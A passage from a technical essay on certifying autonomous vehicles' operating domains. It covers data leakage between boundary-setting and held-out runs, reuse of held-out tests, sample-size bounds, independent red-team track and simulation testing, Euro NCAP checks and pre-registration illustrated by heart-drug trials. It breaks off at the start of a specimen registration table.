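Step 5 is the hardest to keep to, because the developer may want to remove cells that fail on the held-out runs. In the equal-cell grid, about 23 of the 36 approved cells will have at least one failure in their 50 fresh runs. If the developer removes those 23 and submits the other 13, the true failure rate in the 13 is still 2%, even though their 650 fresh runs are all clean and seem to give a bound of 0.46%. The developer has now used the held-out runs to move the boundary, so it needs new runs to certify the smaller domain.

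### Dividing by drive, date and place

The check works only if the held-out data are independent of the data used to set the boundary, and randomly dividing runs or images seldom ensures this. A car that records ten images a second collects 600 nearly identical images during a minute at a red light. If these are divided at random, the held-out data will contain many near-copies of the boundary data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes such leakage as information that enters during development but would normally be unavailable in use, and recommends separating data by place, time and feature.

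Splitting whole test runs at random can also leak information between the two halves. Suppose a vehicle fails at a junction only when the sun is low behind the oncoming traffic. The sun is low there on one day in ten, and the vehicle then fails half of its runs, so its overall failure rate is 5%. A team makes 600 runs there over two days and splits them at random into two halves of 300. There is an 81% chance that neither day had a low sun. In that case neither half contains a failure, and the held-out half seems to show a failure rate below 1%.

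If the team instead holds out one of the two days, it will probably still see no failures, but it will know that it has one independent observation, not 300. Thirty held-out days without a failure would be real evidence, because a fault that appears on one day in ten has only a 4% chance of not appearing in 30 days.

Statisticians have a rough formula for this loss. If n runs come from drives of m runs each, and the correlation between two runs of the same drive is ρ, they are worth about

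n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,800 runs from 36 drives of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 305 runs. A clean record then gives a bound of 1% instead of 0.17%.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measures how much leakage can inflate a driving system's score on NAVSIMv1, a public benchmark of recorded scenes from four cities. A model plans a path for each scene, and its score out of 100 drops if the path would leave the road, come too close to something or make too little progress. Poh, Rösch and Stiller found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so a model can score well by memorising places instead of interpreting the scene.

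They divided the same data by region, which cut the overlap to 0.2%, and trained each model twice, once on each division. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when their training data did not include those places. A simple model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest drop, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

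Poh and his co-authors have good evidence that memory of places caused most of this. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere. The models trained on the original division also drew road layouts that no camera could see. When the researchers scored each version on its own test set, the three models lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points. This comparison hid most of the effect because the two test sets were not equally difficult.

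Other researchers looked for the same effect and did not find it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed every Pittsburgh scene from the training data of DrivoR, one of the models in the Karlsruhe study, and tested it only in Pittsburgh. Its score on a later version of the benchmark rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed two towns from the training data for a simulated benchmark, DrivoR's score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They conclude that memory of places is unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance.

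Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, and each lost about 11 points. They note that the later benchmark also scores rendered views from positions off the recorded path, and they leave open whether remembering a place helps with those views. The size of the leak therefore seems to depend on the model and the test. A developer can measure the leak in its own system by splitting its data both ways and comparing the results on the same scenes.

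Both studies deal with leaks from training data into test data. Neither measured how much a developer gains when the data that set its boundary and the data that certify it share drives or places, but the same mechanism could apply. If the training logs cover the junctions in both sets, a cell can enter the domain because the model has memorized its junctions, and then pass the held-out check for the same reason.

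Whether held-out data can come from the same streets as the training data depends on what the developer claims. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined two datasets that researchers use to train models that draw road maps from sensor data. The compilers had divided the data by time, which prevents the same car from appearing in the same position in both the training and test parts. That is suitable for testing how well a model detects cars, but not how well it maps unfamiliar roads, because the test cars revisited the same streets. The paper offers two replacement splits, one that separates districts within the same cities and one that separates whole cities.

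A robotaxi company that applies to drive in a few mapped districts may rely on its knowledge of those streets. It can hold out data from later dates on the same streets, but its claim then covers only those streets. A manufacturer that applies to drive on every motorway in a country needs to hold out data from whole regions.

A year of test logs covers many software releases. If the team splits those logs at random, the held-out failure rate is an average that includes releases no longer in use. The developer can use old releases to draw the boundary, but it should take the certifying runs only from the version it will deploy. If it also wants to claim that the boundary will still hold after updates, it has to check the boundary on a release whose logs were not used to draw it.

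### Using held-out data more than once

A developer that fails the check will normally repair the vehicle and try again. Suppose an authority asks for 1,000 runs without a failure. A vehicle that fails 0.3% of the time passes such a test about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. If the developer makes ten attempts, each with 1,000 new runs, and its repairs change nothing, its chance of passing at least once is

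1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

An authority told only about the passing test sees the same record it would see from a developer that passed on the first attempt. The repairs may have made the vehicle better than the versions that failed, but a single pass cannot show whether the last repair worked or the vehicle passed by chance.

The developer can allow for extra attempts by making each test longer. If it commits to at most ten attempts, it can accept a 0.5% chance of a false pass on each, which takes about 1,760 runs per test instead of 1,000. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can accept a 2.5% chance on the first and 1.25% on the second, and halve it again for each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then takes about 1,230 runs, and each later test takes about 230 more than the one before.

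These calculations assume new runs for every attempt. In simulation, it takes less work to keep 1,000 held-out scenarios and rerun them after each repair. But if the engineers can look at the failures, reusing the scenarios leads to the pesticide paradox that Koopman and his co-authors describe.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit what the analyst learns from held-out data. Its method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as the failure rate in a candidate domain, and the program compares its average in the analyst's own data with its average in the held-out data. If the two are close, the program confirms only that. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns very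 little about the held-out data as long as the two averages are usually close. The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, provided the records are independent and the analyst does not overfit too often.

The noise makes Thresholdout poorly suited to measuring rare failures. An average over 10,000 records can vary by about half a percentage point through chance alone, and Thresholdout has to add noise of about that size or larger to hide individual records. This hardly matters for an image classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, but an assessor would learn almost nothing about whether a vehicle fails 0.1% or 0.3% of the time.

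Another result in the same paper suits pass-or-fail tests better. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k things it could have learned, so the risk of error at the next step grows by a factor of at most 2^k. A developer that is told only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass can reach its tenth attempt in only one way, by failing the first nine. The correction for ten attempts therefore still holds if the developer uses the same 1,760 held-out scenarios every time, as long as nobody shows it which ones went wrong.

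Detailed feedback requires many more scenarios. A developer that learns which of its 36 cells had failures receives up to 36 bits of information. To keep the risk of a false pass at 5% on its next attempt with the same scenarios, it would need about 9,300 of them without a failure instead of 1,000.

Reuse may do less harm in practice than these worst cases suggest. Dwork and colleagues mention ImageNet, an image-recognition competition whose held-out images researchers reused many times. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images by imitating the original method. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the classifiers that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones. If reuse had inflated the old scores, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because researchers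 had tuned them most heavily against the old images. Recht and his co-authors attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

This is only partly reassuring for a driving domain. The competition ranks classifiers that make many mistakes, whereas an authority wants to know how often a rare event actually happens. A developer that draws its own boundary can also exclude the conditions in which its system fails, while ImageNet researchers could not drop the kinds of image their classifiers got wrong.

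### How many runs a fixed domain needs

Once the boundary is fixed, the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out determines the number of runs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) distinguish between checking a domain that somebody supplies and searching for a safe domain within it. For the check, they describe each moment of driving as a state, which includes the vehicles' positions and speeds and possibly road and weather conditions. A vehicle is safe in a set of states if the set contains no collisions and the vehicle never leaves the set after starting in it.

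No finite number of tests can prove that, so they allow an exception ε, the chance that a state drawn at random from the set leads out of it at the next step. If N runs from random starting states all stay inside, the exception is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, as long as

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.001, this gives 4,603 runs at 99% confidence and just under 3,000 at 95%. The rule of three comes from the same calculation at 95% confidence.

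The guarantee holds only if the starting states are drawn independently from the distribution of states in the domain and the tester can start a run from any state as often as necessary. Weng and colleagues note that this is not strictly possible in real-world tests and that they mainly have simulation in mind. Their bound therefore applies to the simulated vehicle, and the developer needs other evidence that the simulator resembles the road.

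They also show how to test with fewer runs. If the state can change only a little in one step, the vehicle must come near the edge of the set before leaving it, so the tester needs to start runs only near the edge. For example, a car 60 metres behind another cannot hit it in the next tenth of a second.

ε is the probability that the car leaves the set in a single step, and leaving the set need not mean a crash. If the set requires a gap of 30 metres to the car in front, a car that closes to 29 metres has left it. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so a car with ε = 0.001 could leave its set about 36 times in that hour.

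The same group applied these ideas to recorded driving in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021). They remove the states connected with collisions and wrap a tight envelope around the rest to form the domain. Then they replay the same recordings and calculate ε from the number of transitions that stay inside the envelope. The recordings are therefore both boundary data and certifying data. The formula for ε comes from a theorem that takes the set as given, but here the counted transitions helped to draw it. The group could avoid the problem by drawing the envelope from some drives and counting transitions in others.

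For 40.8 kilometres of Waymo's recorded driving, the method gives an ε of 0.00089 at 99.9% confidence. The older approach, which uses only the distance driven without a crash, gives a failure rate of up to 0.24 per mile at the same confidence. The two figures aren't directly comparable because ε is measured per transition, though Weng and colleagues present their much smaller figures as more precise. At 30 mph and ten transitions a second, a mile has 1,200 transitions, so an ε of 0.00089 allows about one departure from the domain per mile. They warn that the Waymo result may not represent the cars' actual safety, because they don't know how the company selected and processed the recordings. The formula also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is false for software that uses a memory of recent events.

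Serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes far more driving than any of these tests. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. At two million miles a week, the pace NHTSA reported for Waymo in 2025, that would take about three years, and the software and the boundary would have to stay the same throughout. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need nearly seven billion miles to show that it was any safer.

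A developer cannot do that much driving every time it redraws its boundary. It can instead count more frequent events, such as minor collisions or hard braking, and bound their rate with a few million miles or a few thousand simulated runs. That bound covers only those events, so the developer has to argue separately that their rate rises and falls with the rate of fatal crashes.

### Holding out a city or a season

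Held-out runs from the same test campaign remove the selection bias but not the coverage gap. If the team in the road-works example divides its runs into two halves at random, both halves will show about the same failure rate, a tenth of the rate on the road. The agreement may persuade the team that it has measured the on-road rate.

Driving in a held-out city or season can differ from driving in the rest of the data, so the results can differ too. The sensor-based models that Poh and colleagues trained without Pittsburgh lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other three cities. Memorization probably does not explain all of the loss, since the model without sensors also lost 3.3 points there. A city can have unfamiliar junctions and driving habits as well as unfamiliar streets.

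The developer can also learn from the held-out city without counting failures, by listing every kind of encounter in that city's logs and marking those that the other cities' logs don't contain. The share of the held-out city's unusual encounters that are of marked kinds, say 2%, is a direct but rough measure of how much the tests in the other cities omitted.

One city counts as a single observation, however many miles the fleet drives there. If a vehicle passed in ten cities chosen at random, it could still fail in up to 26% of all cities, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. The result also depends on which cities the team holds out, so Lilja and colleagues recommend holding out each group of cities in turn and averaging the results. A developer can do this during development, but the final check needs a city that its engineers have never used.

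Seasons bring snow, low sun and fallen leaves, and they also change what people do. A check of Waymo's August 2025 release in the first weeks of term would have included many more stopped school buses than a check in July. Holding out a winter causes delay, because the developer has to freeze the software in autumn and wait. The alternative is to replay an earlier winter's recordings, but in a plain replay the other drivers do what they did at the time, even if the new software brakes where the old software didn't.

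A held-out condition must also lie inside the domain for its results to certify anything. If the domain excludes snow, tests during a snowy winter can show only whether the vehicle recognises snow and stops.

Each city can serve as held-out data only once. After engineers have studied the failures there and fixed the vehicle, the city's logs become part of the data that defines the boundary, so a company that operates in six cities soon runs out of unused ones. Some conditions are also rare everywhere, such as a burning tanker on a motorway, and will probably be missing from the held-out city too unless somebody tests for them deliberately.

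## Independent red-team testing

A red team is a group of testers, independent of the developer, who take the claimed domain as given and look for failures inside it. Testers can only test for conditions they have thought of, and the engineers who left a burning tanker off their list may be the wrong people to notice that it is missing.

### Four kinds of independence

Independence in testing can concern who chooses the scenarios, who runs them, who pays and who may publish. The circularity objection depends mainly on who chooses the scenarios. A developer that chooses them can pick conditions where it already knows the vehicle passes, even if a university runs the tests. The vehicle can fail when outsiders choose the scenarios within a fixed operating domain, even if the developer's own staff run the tests and the outsiders only check the logs.

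A developer that pays its red team may still get an honest list of failures, but in practice it can also look for a lenient team. The authority has to see every result. Otherwise the developer can shelve a bad report, hire another team and submit the first clean one, which gives it the same chances to pass by luck as repeated attempts on held-out data. Answering the circularity objection doesn't require making the results public, though the public may have its own reasons for wanting to see them.

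A developer that uses held-out data honestly needs outsiders mainly for the coverage gap, which its held-out runs leave open.

### From a hazard to a test

A red team starts with a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. For example, the team might ask what software error could make a car drive past a stopped school bus. One possible error is that the car wrongly calculates that it is blocking the bus. The team then builds a scenario around that error with adjustable parameters, such as the gap to the bus and the angle of approach, and searches in a simulator for values at which the vehicle fails.

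An independent red team can stage the worst cases on a track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, on a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on flat robotic platforms, low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The platforms adjusted their approach to the Tesla's position and speed, which the testers measured with a satellite receiver fixed to the car. The testers sent the car no information and used none of its internal data. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, ten passes would still leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Liu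 and colleagues wanted only to show that such tests are feasible.

Track tests can also include bad weather. The American Center for Mobility, a proving ground in Michigan, has run pedestrian and emergency-vehicle scenarios in simulated rain and fog.

A red team cannot safely stage hazards on public roads, but its members can order robotaxi rides unannounced, like any other passenger, at times and places chosen from their hazard analysis, and record what the car does. The developer cannot prepare the car for them, and they ride with the same software as the public. The Austin school district's count of illegal school bus passes worked similarly, since Waymo chose neither the buses nor the days. Unannounced rides seldom encounter rare hazards, so they mostly test common conditions.

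### Finding a small pocket of failures

Suppose the vehicle fails in a pocket that fills 0.1% of its domain, such as one narrow combination of speed, gap and sun angle, and passes everywhere else. One random test misses the pocket with probability 0.999, so the chance that 1,000 random tests hit it at least once is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If a red team picks its tests independently and at random from the approved domain, it would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting a pocket of failures that fills 0.1% of the domain. If the pocket fills only 0.01%, 1,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of hitting it.

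A directed search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. It needs graded results, because a long series of plain passes doesn't show where to test next. VerifAI, the toolkit that Torfah and colleagues used to learn their monitors, calculates a margin for each run, which is positive if the vehicle met its specification and negative if it did not. If the margin shrinks steadily towards the pocket, the search can follow the decrease there. Ten halvings reduce a domain to about 0.1% of its size, so if a few tests are enough to choose the worse half each time, a few dozen will reach the pocket. Even a rough search that raises the pocket's share of the tests from 0.1% to 5% has a 95% chance of hitting it within about 60 tests.

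A directed search works only if the vehicle's safety margin shrinks as conditions approach those that cause failure. If a software fault appears suddenly at one particular arrangement of cars, the margin does not shrink beforehand, and the search may do no better than random testing. A directed search that finds no failures also gives no upper bound on the failure rate, because the rule of three assumes random tests.

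### Breaking and repairing TaxiNet

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, went through a full round of such testing before Torfah's group used it for monitors. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. Boeing supplied the network and the requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. Boeing withheld the training images, so the testers at Berkeley could not know in advance where the gaps were. The results were not fully independent, because research agencies and Toyota were among the funders and two Boeing researchers are co-authors.

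The first step was falsification, which means looking for conditions in which a system breaks its specification. Because the simulated aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the line, the testers relaxed the requirement, giving it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and requiring it to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. They drew more than 4,000 starting situations at random. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that the testers did not need a directed search.

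To find the causes, the testers plotted the margin against each parameter. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway if it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it, where the airport map showed another runway crossing and obscuring the painted markings. On clear afternoons, it did poorly at some times and well at others, although the images were bright. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it, and that clouds made the shadow much fainter. They reran clear days with and without simulated shadows, changing only the time of day. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

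They also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

Fremont and his co-authors then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
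| Retrained on randomly drawn situations | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread situations | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the failure at the intersection was harder to fix. The last version rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the testers further trained the version that met the requirement in 82% of runs, using 20% more images, all from the intersection, and its success rate fell to 73%. A repair aimed at one failure can create others, so tests passed before the repair are weak evidence about the repaired system.

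At this stage, the testers used VerifAI to run a directed search for failures of the first retrained version. After about 1,200 runs, it was placing 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, the tenth of the runway that contains the intersection, although it had no map.

The percentages come from a copy of the network that the Berkeley team trained after Boeing disclosed the details, although the original had behaved similarly. They also apply to the testers' mix of situations, in which an aircraft is as likely to start 8 metres off the line as on it. The retrained versions learned from images drawn from much the same description as the test runs, so the improvement may not extend beyond that description.

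### What a failure proves

If a developer claims that its domain contains no situation in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian, one reproducible collision refutes the claim, no matter how many tests the vehicle passes. The collision has to be reproducible because a simulator can also go wrong. A single failure does not refute a claim that the vehicle fails less than 0.1% of the time, so the red team has to estimate the failure rate to test that claim.

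Deliberately chosen tests do not directly give a failure rate for ordinary driving. If a team tries the 50 hardest cases it can think of and the vehicle fails 20, the 40% failure rate depends as much on the team's skill at finding hard cases as on the vehicle. To estimate the rate in ordinary driving, the team has to weight its results by how often each condition occurs, as in the road-works example. If a red team spent 500 of 1,000 runs on road works with that vehicle, it would see about 50 failures, a raw rate of 5%, and weighting would bring the estimate down to 0.1%, close to the true 0.11%. But the other 500 runs would probably contain no failures, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in the remaining 99% of driving. A team that picked its cases by hunch doesn't know the weights, so it can't make this correction.

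### A third-party test of Autoware

In their main study, the Mcity researchers combined both types of test to evaluate Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that anyone can test without permission. They treated its domain as city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather.

For the first test, the researchers chose 14 driving skills that cover the main types of collision, which account for 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. They generated between 33 and 99 cases for each skill. The cut-in cases, in which another car changes lanes just ahead, came from 11,701 recorded examples. The researchers calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each situation, dropped those that were trivial or impossible to survive, and sampled most heavily from the most dangerous of the rest. They ran each case three times, and the vehicle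 failed a skill if it collided even once.

Autoware passed six of the 14 tests, including car-following and stopping at traffic lights. It collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Any developer would notice failures that frequent, but would more easily miss those in the unprotected left turn, where Autoware crashed in only 2.6% of runs. At that rate, a developer that runs each cell 30 times and keeps the cells without a crash would have a 46% chance of keeping this one.

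The passes are harder to interpret. Autoware passed the cut-in test with no collisions in 36 cases. If those cases had been random, the upper bound on its collision rate would be about 8%. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim for 95% confidence by assuming that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The riskier the case, the narrower the range of cases they treat as similar. This assumption is reasonable for braking distances, but here it is about how the software behaves.

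The researchers' second test found a fault of the kind that breaks the circularity. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through a simulated copy of the Mcity site, in traffic modelled on human drivers. At dangerous moments, the simulator picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made it drive badly more often than a person would. At one small roundabout, Autoware tried to steer around a car that was edging in and got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. Autoware also repeatedly hit cars that forced their way in from side roads, and it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light.

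Because the simulator recorded how much it had distorted the traffic, the researchers could calculate an unbiased crash rate:

crash rate ≈ (w_1 · c_1 + w_2 · c_2 + … + w_n · c_n) / n

Here c_i is 1 if lap i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the probability of that lap's events in normal traffic divided by their probability in the distorted traffic. The result was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles, and the simulated human drivers crashed at nearly the same rate as the real ones.

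The thousandfold difference comes from planning alone, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. A complete vehicle might do worse. The result also does not carry over to commercial robotaxis, which Liu and colleagues think may perform better. The simulator's measure of danger is based on how a human driver would cope, so it does not emphasize situations that are difficult only for software.

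### Checking a maker's own predictions

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, checks makers' claims differently. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), July 2026 version, covers automatic braking and warnings in cars that people drive, not automated driving. It divides each scenario into a grid, for example by the car's speed and the point of impact. Before testing, the maker predicts a colour for every cell, from green (best) to red (worst). Euro NCAP then picks three to five cells at random from each scenario's standard range, and a laboratory tests them. If a result falls short of the prediction, the maker may pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

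The maker therefore commits itself before it knows which cells Euro NCAP will check. If it offers only its own word, three passes out of three keep the full score for the scenario, two keep 67% and fewer keep nothing. Suppose a car performs well in 90% of the cells and the maker claims all of them. On average it keeps

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 × 0.67 ≈ 89%

of the points, against 90% for an honest claim, so exaggerating gains it nothing. The maker can still leave out cells where the car does badly by predicting red. Euro NCAP does not test red cells, but they score zero. A developer that cuts a cell from an operating domain may lose business there, but its safety record only improves.

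Euro NCAP's checks are weakest in the conditions where an operating domain most needs them. For rain, fog and low sun, Euro NCAP relies on the maker's own data from real driving and schedules no verification tests. For some other conditions, such as cluttered streets, it tests only if its secretariat asks. On independence, Euro NCAP chooses the cells and a laboratory runs them. Its *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) covers sponsorship of the tested models.

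Mcity offers its two tests as a programme for outside assessment. Mcity (2019) began with a track test for vehicles that had not yet driven on public roads. University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) describes the programme's use on a May Mobility shuttle identical to those the company planned to run in Detroit. In February 2026 Mcity's director, Henry Liu, told a congressional subcommittee that the programme was "a practical blueprint for third-party, performance-based assessment" (Mcity, 2026). The testers choose skills from a general library to match the domain of the deployment area, so the tests the developer has already passed do not affect the choice. Mcity is a public-private partnership, so its funding is less clearly independent. It has published Autoware's results for each skill, but an opinion article from Mcity in The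 Hill gives only a group description of the commercial systems that took the licensing test. The testers found several deficiencies in those systems that required software changes.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case, and Liu and colleagues describe it as providing methods for assessing that case. An independent assessor can find a circular argument by reviewing the safety case if she asks which test results set the boundary and how many cells the developer started with. If she sees only the developer's evidence and chooses no tests of her own, she can judge whether that evidence supports the claim and may notice conditions it omits, but she will not learn how the vehicle behaves in those conditions.

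### When the developer cuts out each finding

A developer can use a red team's findings to set the boundary of the operating domain. The monitors that Torfah and colleagues built use failures this way by design, which is sensible for a monitor. But if a developer removes every failure the team found from the domain and then reports that an independent team knows of no failure inside it, the claim is circular.

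A domain might contain 100 separate pockets, each filling 0.1% of it, in which the vehicle always fails, so the vehicle's overall failure rate is 10%. A red team runs 1,000 random tests and sees about 100 failures, in about 63 different pockets. The developer removes those 63 pockets from the domain. The other 900 runs are clean and seem to give an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate in the smaller domain, but 37 pockets remain, and the true rate there is 3.9%. The bound is again about twelve times too low, even though independent testers chose and ran every test.

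About 37 pockets will have turned up exactly once in the red team's log of 1,000 random tests. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next random test hits a new pocket is therefore about 37 in 1,000, or 3.7%. An assessor can calculate this from the full log but not from the final boundary alone.

To avoid reintroducing the circularity, the red team should report the failures it finds against the domain as it stood before the tests, and should test again with new scenarios after any part of the domain is excluded. The developer should also have to exclude the causes of failures instead of individual failures, as in the fog example. Excluding clear afternoons would have removed TaxiNet's failures from that runway's record, but on a runway facing another way, the aircraft's shadow would fall across the picture at a different hour. An exclusion based on the cause would cover any time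 the shadow is in view. The authority could also follow Euro NCAP and count every exclusion against the applicant, at least by publishing how much of the original domain is left.

### Cost, access and imitation

The most obvious objection is cost. Track tests are slow, and Liu and colleagues attribute their small number of physical tests to limited resources. Simulation is much cheaper. Their 3,500 simulated laps took about 936 hours of computing on rented servers, and TaxiNet's 4,000 runs add up to only about 33 hours of simulated taxiing. A red team can search in simulation and repeat a handful of the worst cases on the track, as long as it also retests some of the cases that passed, because a simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones.

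Getting access to the system is a harder problem. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it from outside, but a robotaxi is not for sale, and a simulation requires the developer's software. Boeing showed that a company can hand over a system without revealing how it trained that system. The red team also has to know the boundary of the operating domain. A developer that treats the details of its domain as proprietary, like the one Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed, cannot claim that outsiders have looked for failures inside it.

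The last objection is that the red team may repeat the developer's own tests, either because it borrows the developer's scenario library or because the developer has learned the red team's. Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, reports that Euro NCAP has faced the second problem, with car makers designing safety technology purely for its tests. Euro NCAP has moved some checks off the track, and *Euro NCAP* (2026), a notice from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), welcomes its decision to verify speed-limit information on real roads. O'Malley (2023), in *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, proposes testing each vehicle on one set of scenarios shared by all vehicles with the same domain and skills, so that an authority can compare them, and on a second, partly random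 set that the developer cannot prepare for.

If the red team borrows test scenarios from the developer, the overlap between their findings can mislead an assessor. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults and the red team finds 30, including ten that the developer also found. The red team has found a quarter of the developer's faults, so if it worked independently, it has probably found about a quarter of all the faults. The total would then be about 120, of which 60 remain undiscovered. If the overlap were 25 instead of ten, the same calculation would give a total of 48, with only three left to find. This second result is reassuring only if the red team wrote its scenarios before it saw the developer's, because copying them would also produce a large overlap.

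## Registering the boundary before the tests

A red team that wrote its scenarios before seeing the developer's must prove that order to an assessor, because the finished results look the same whichever came first. A developer that fixed its boundary before opening its held-out data must do the same. Pre-registration provides the proof by having the developer deposit its boundary, failure measure, pass threshold and analysis plan with a third party, which dates the deposit, before anyone runs the certifying tests.

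Medical researchers adopted this practice because a drug trial offers many chances to succeed by luck. Researchers may record deaths, hospital stays, blood pressure and much else. If the drug does nothing and they check 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show an effect, and they can then write their article around that outcome. A company can also run several trials and publish only those that went well. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would consider new trials only if the sponsors had entered them in a public register before enrolling patients. Each entry names the main outcome and the eligible patients. Researchers can still switch outcomes or leave trials unpublished, but readers can see when an article reports a different outcome from the one registered, and can count the registered trials that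 never led to an article.

*Aegix Pulse*, a 2026 paper on a system that generates personalised content, describes how researchers who get a bad result may change the system, the dataset, the evaluation criteria or the exclusion rules until the result improves. The developer of a driving system can also move the boundary of the system's operating domain.

### A heart drug tested twice

Between 1980 and 1985, researchers in the V-HeFT I trial gave 642 patients with heart failure either a placebo, the drug prazosin, or a combination of hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate. Over an average of 2.3 years, 38.7% of the patients on the combination died, against 44.0% on the placebo. *Medical Management and Device-Based Therapies in Chronic Heart Failure* reports no statistically significant difference among the three groups, while *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* calls the combination's advantage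 marginally significant. In a second trial, 25% of the patients on the combination died within two years, against 18% on another drug, enalapril.

Researchers later divided the V-HeFT I patients into groups and saw signs that the combination had helped those who identified as African-American live longer. This was weak evidence on its own, because the patients could also be grouped by age, sex, weight or severity of illness, and some group would probably have done well by chance, just as a cell can have a clean record by luck.

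The researchers therefore ran a new trial, A-HeFT, from 2001 to 2004, with 1,050 patients who all identified as African-American. The other entry limits were measurable. According to *An Updated Review of the Management of Chronic Heart Failure*, the heart's main pumping chamber had to push out less than 35% of its blood with each beat, or less than 45% if it was enlarged. According to *Hypertension Management in the High Cardiovascular Risk Population*, the main outcome was a score that combined death, a first hospital stay for heart failure and change in quality of life. In the placebo group 10.2% died, compared with 6.2% on the combination. If the drugs had done nothing, the chance of a gap at least that large would have been about 2%. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the combination for heart failure patients who identify as Black.

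The new trial was good evidence because the researchers chose the group from the old patients' results and then counted deaths among new patients. They stopped it early, when many more patients were dying on the placebo. Trials that may stop early need a stopping rule written in advance. If researchers check the results five times at the 5% level and stop as soon as they see a significant effect, a useless drug will appear to work about 14% of the time.

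A-HeFT could not show whether the researchers had chosen the right patient group, because it enrolled nobody outside that group. *Heart Failure Medical Therapy* notes that nobody has replicated the result in a wider population. New tests inside an operating domain have the same limitation. In the grid where the vehicle fails 2% of the time in all 100 cells, new runs in the 36 approved cells would reveal the 2% failure rate, but not that the 64 excluded cells are no worse.

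### A specimen registration

Suppose the developer with that grid has used its first 5,000 runs to choose the 36 cells and now wants to certify them. It could file the following entry with the approval authority.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
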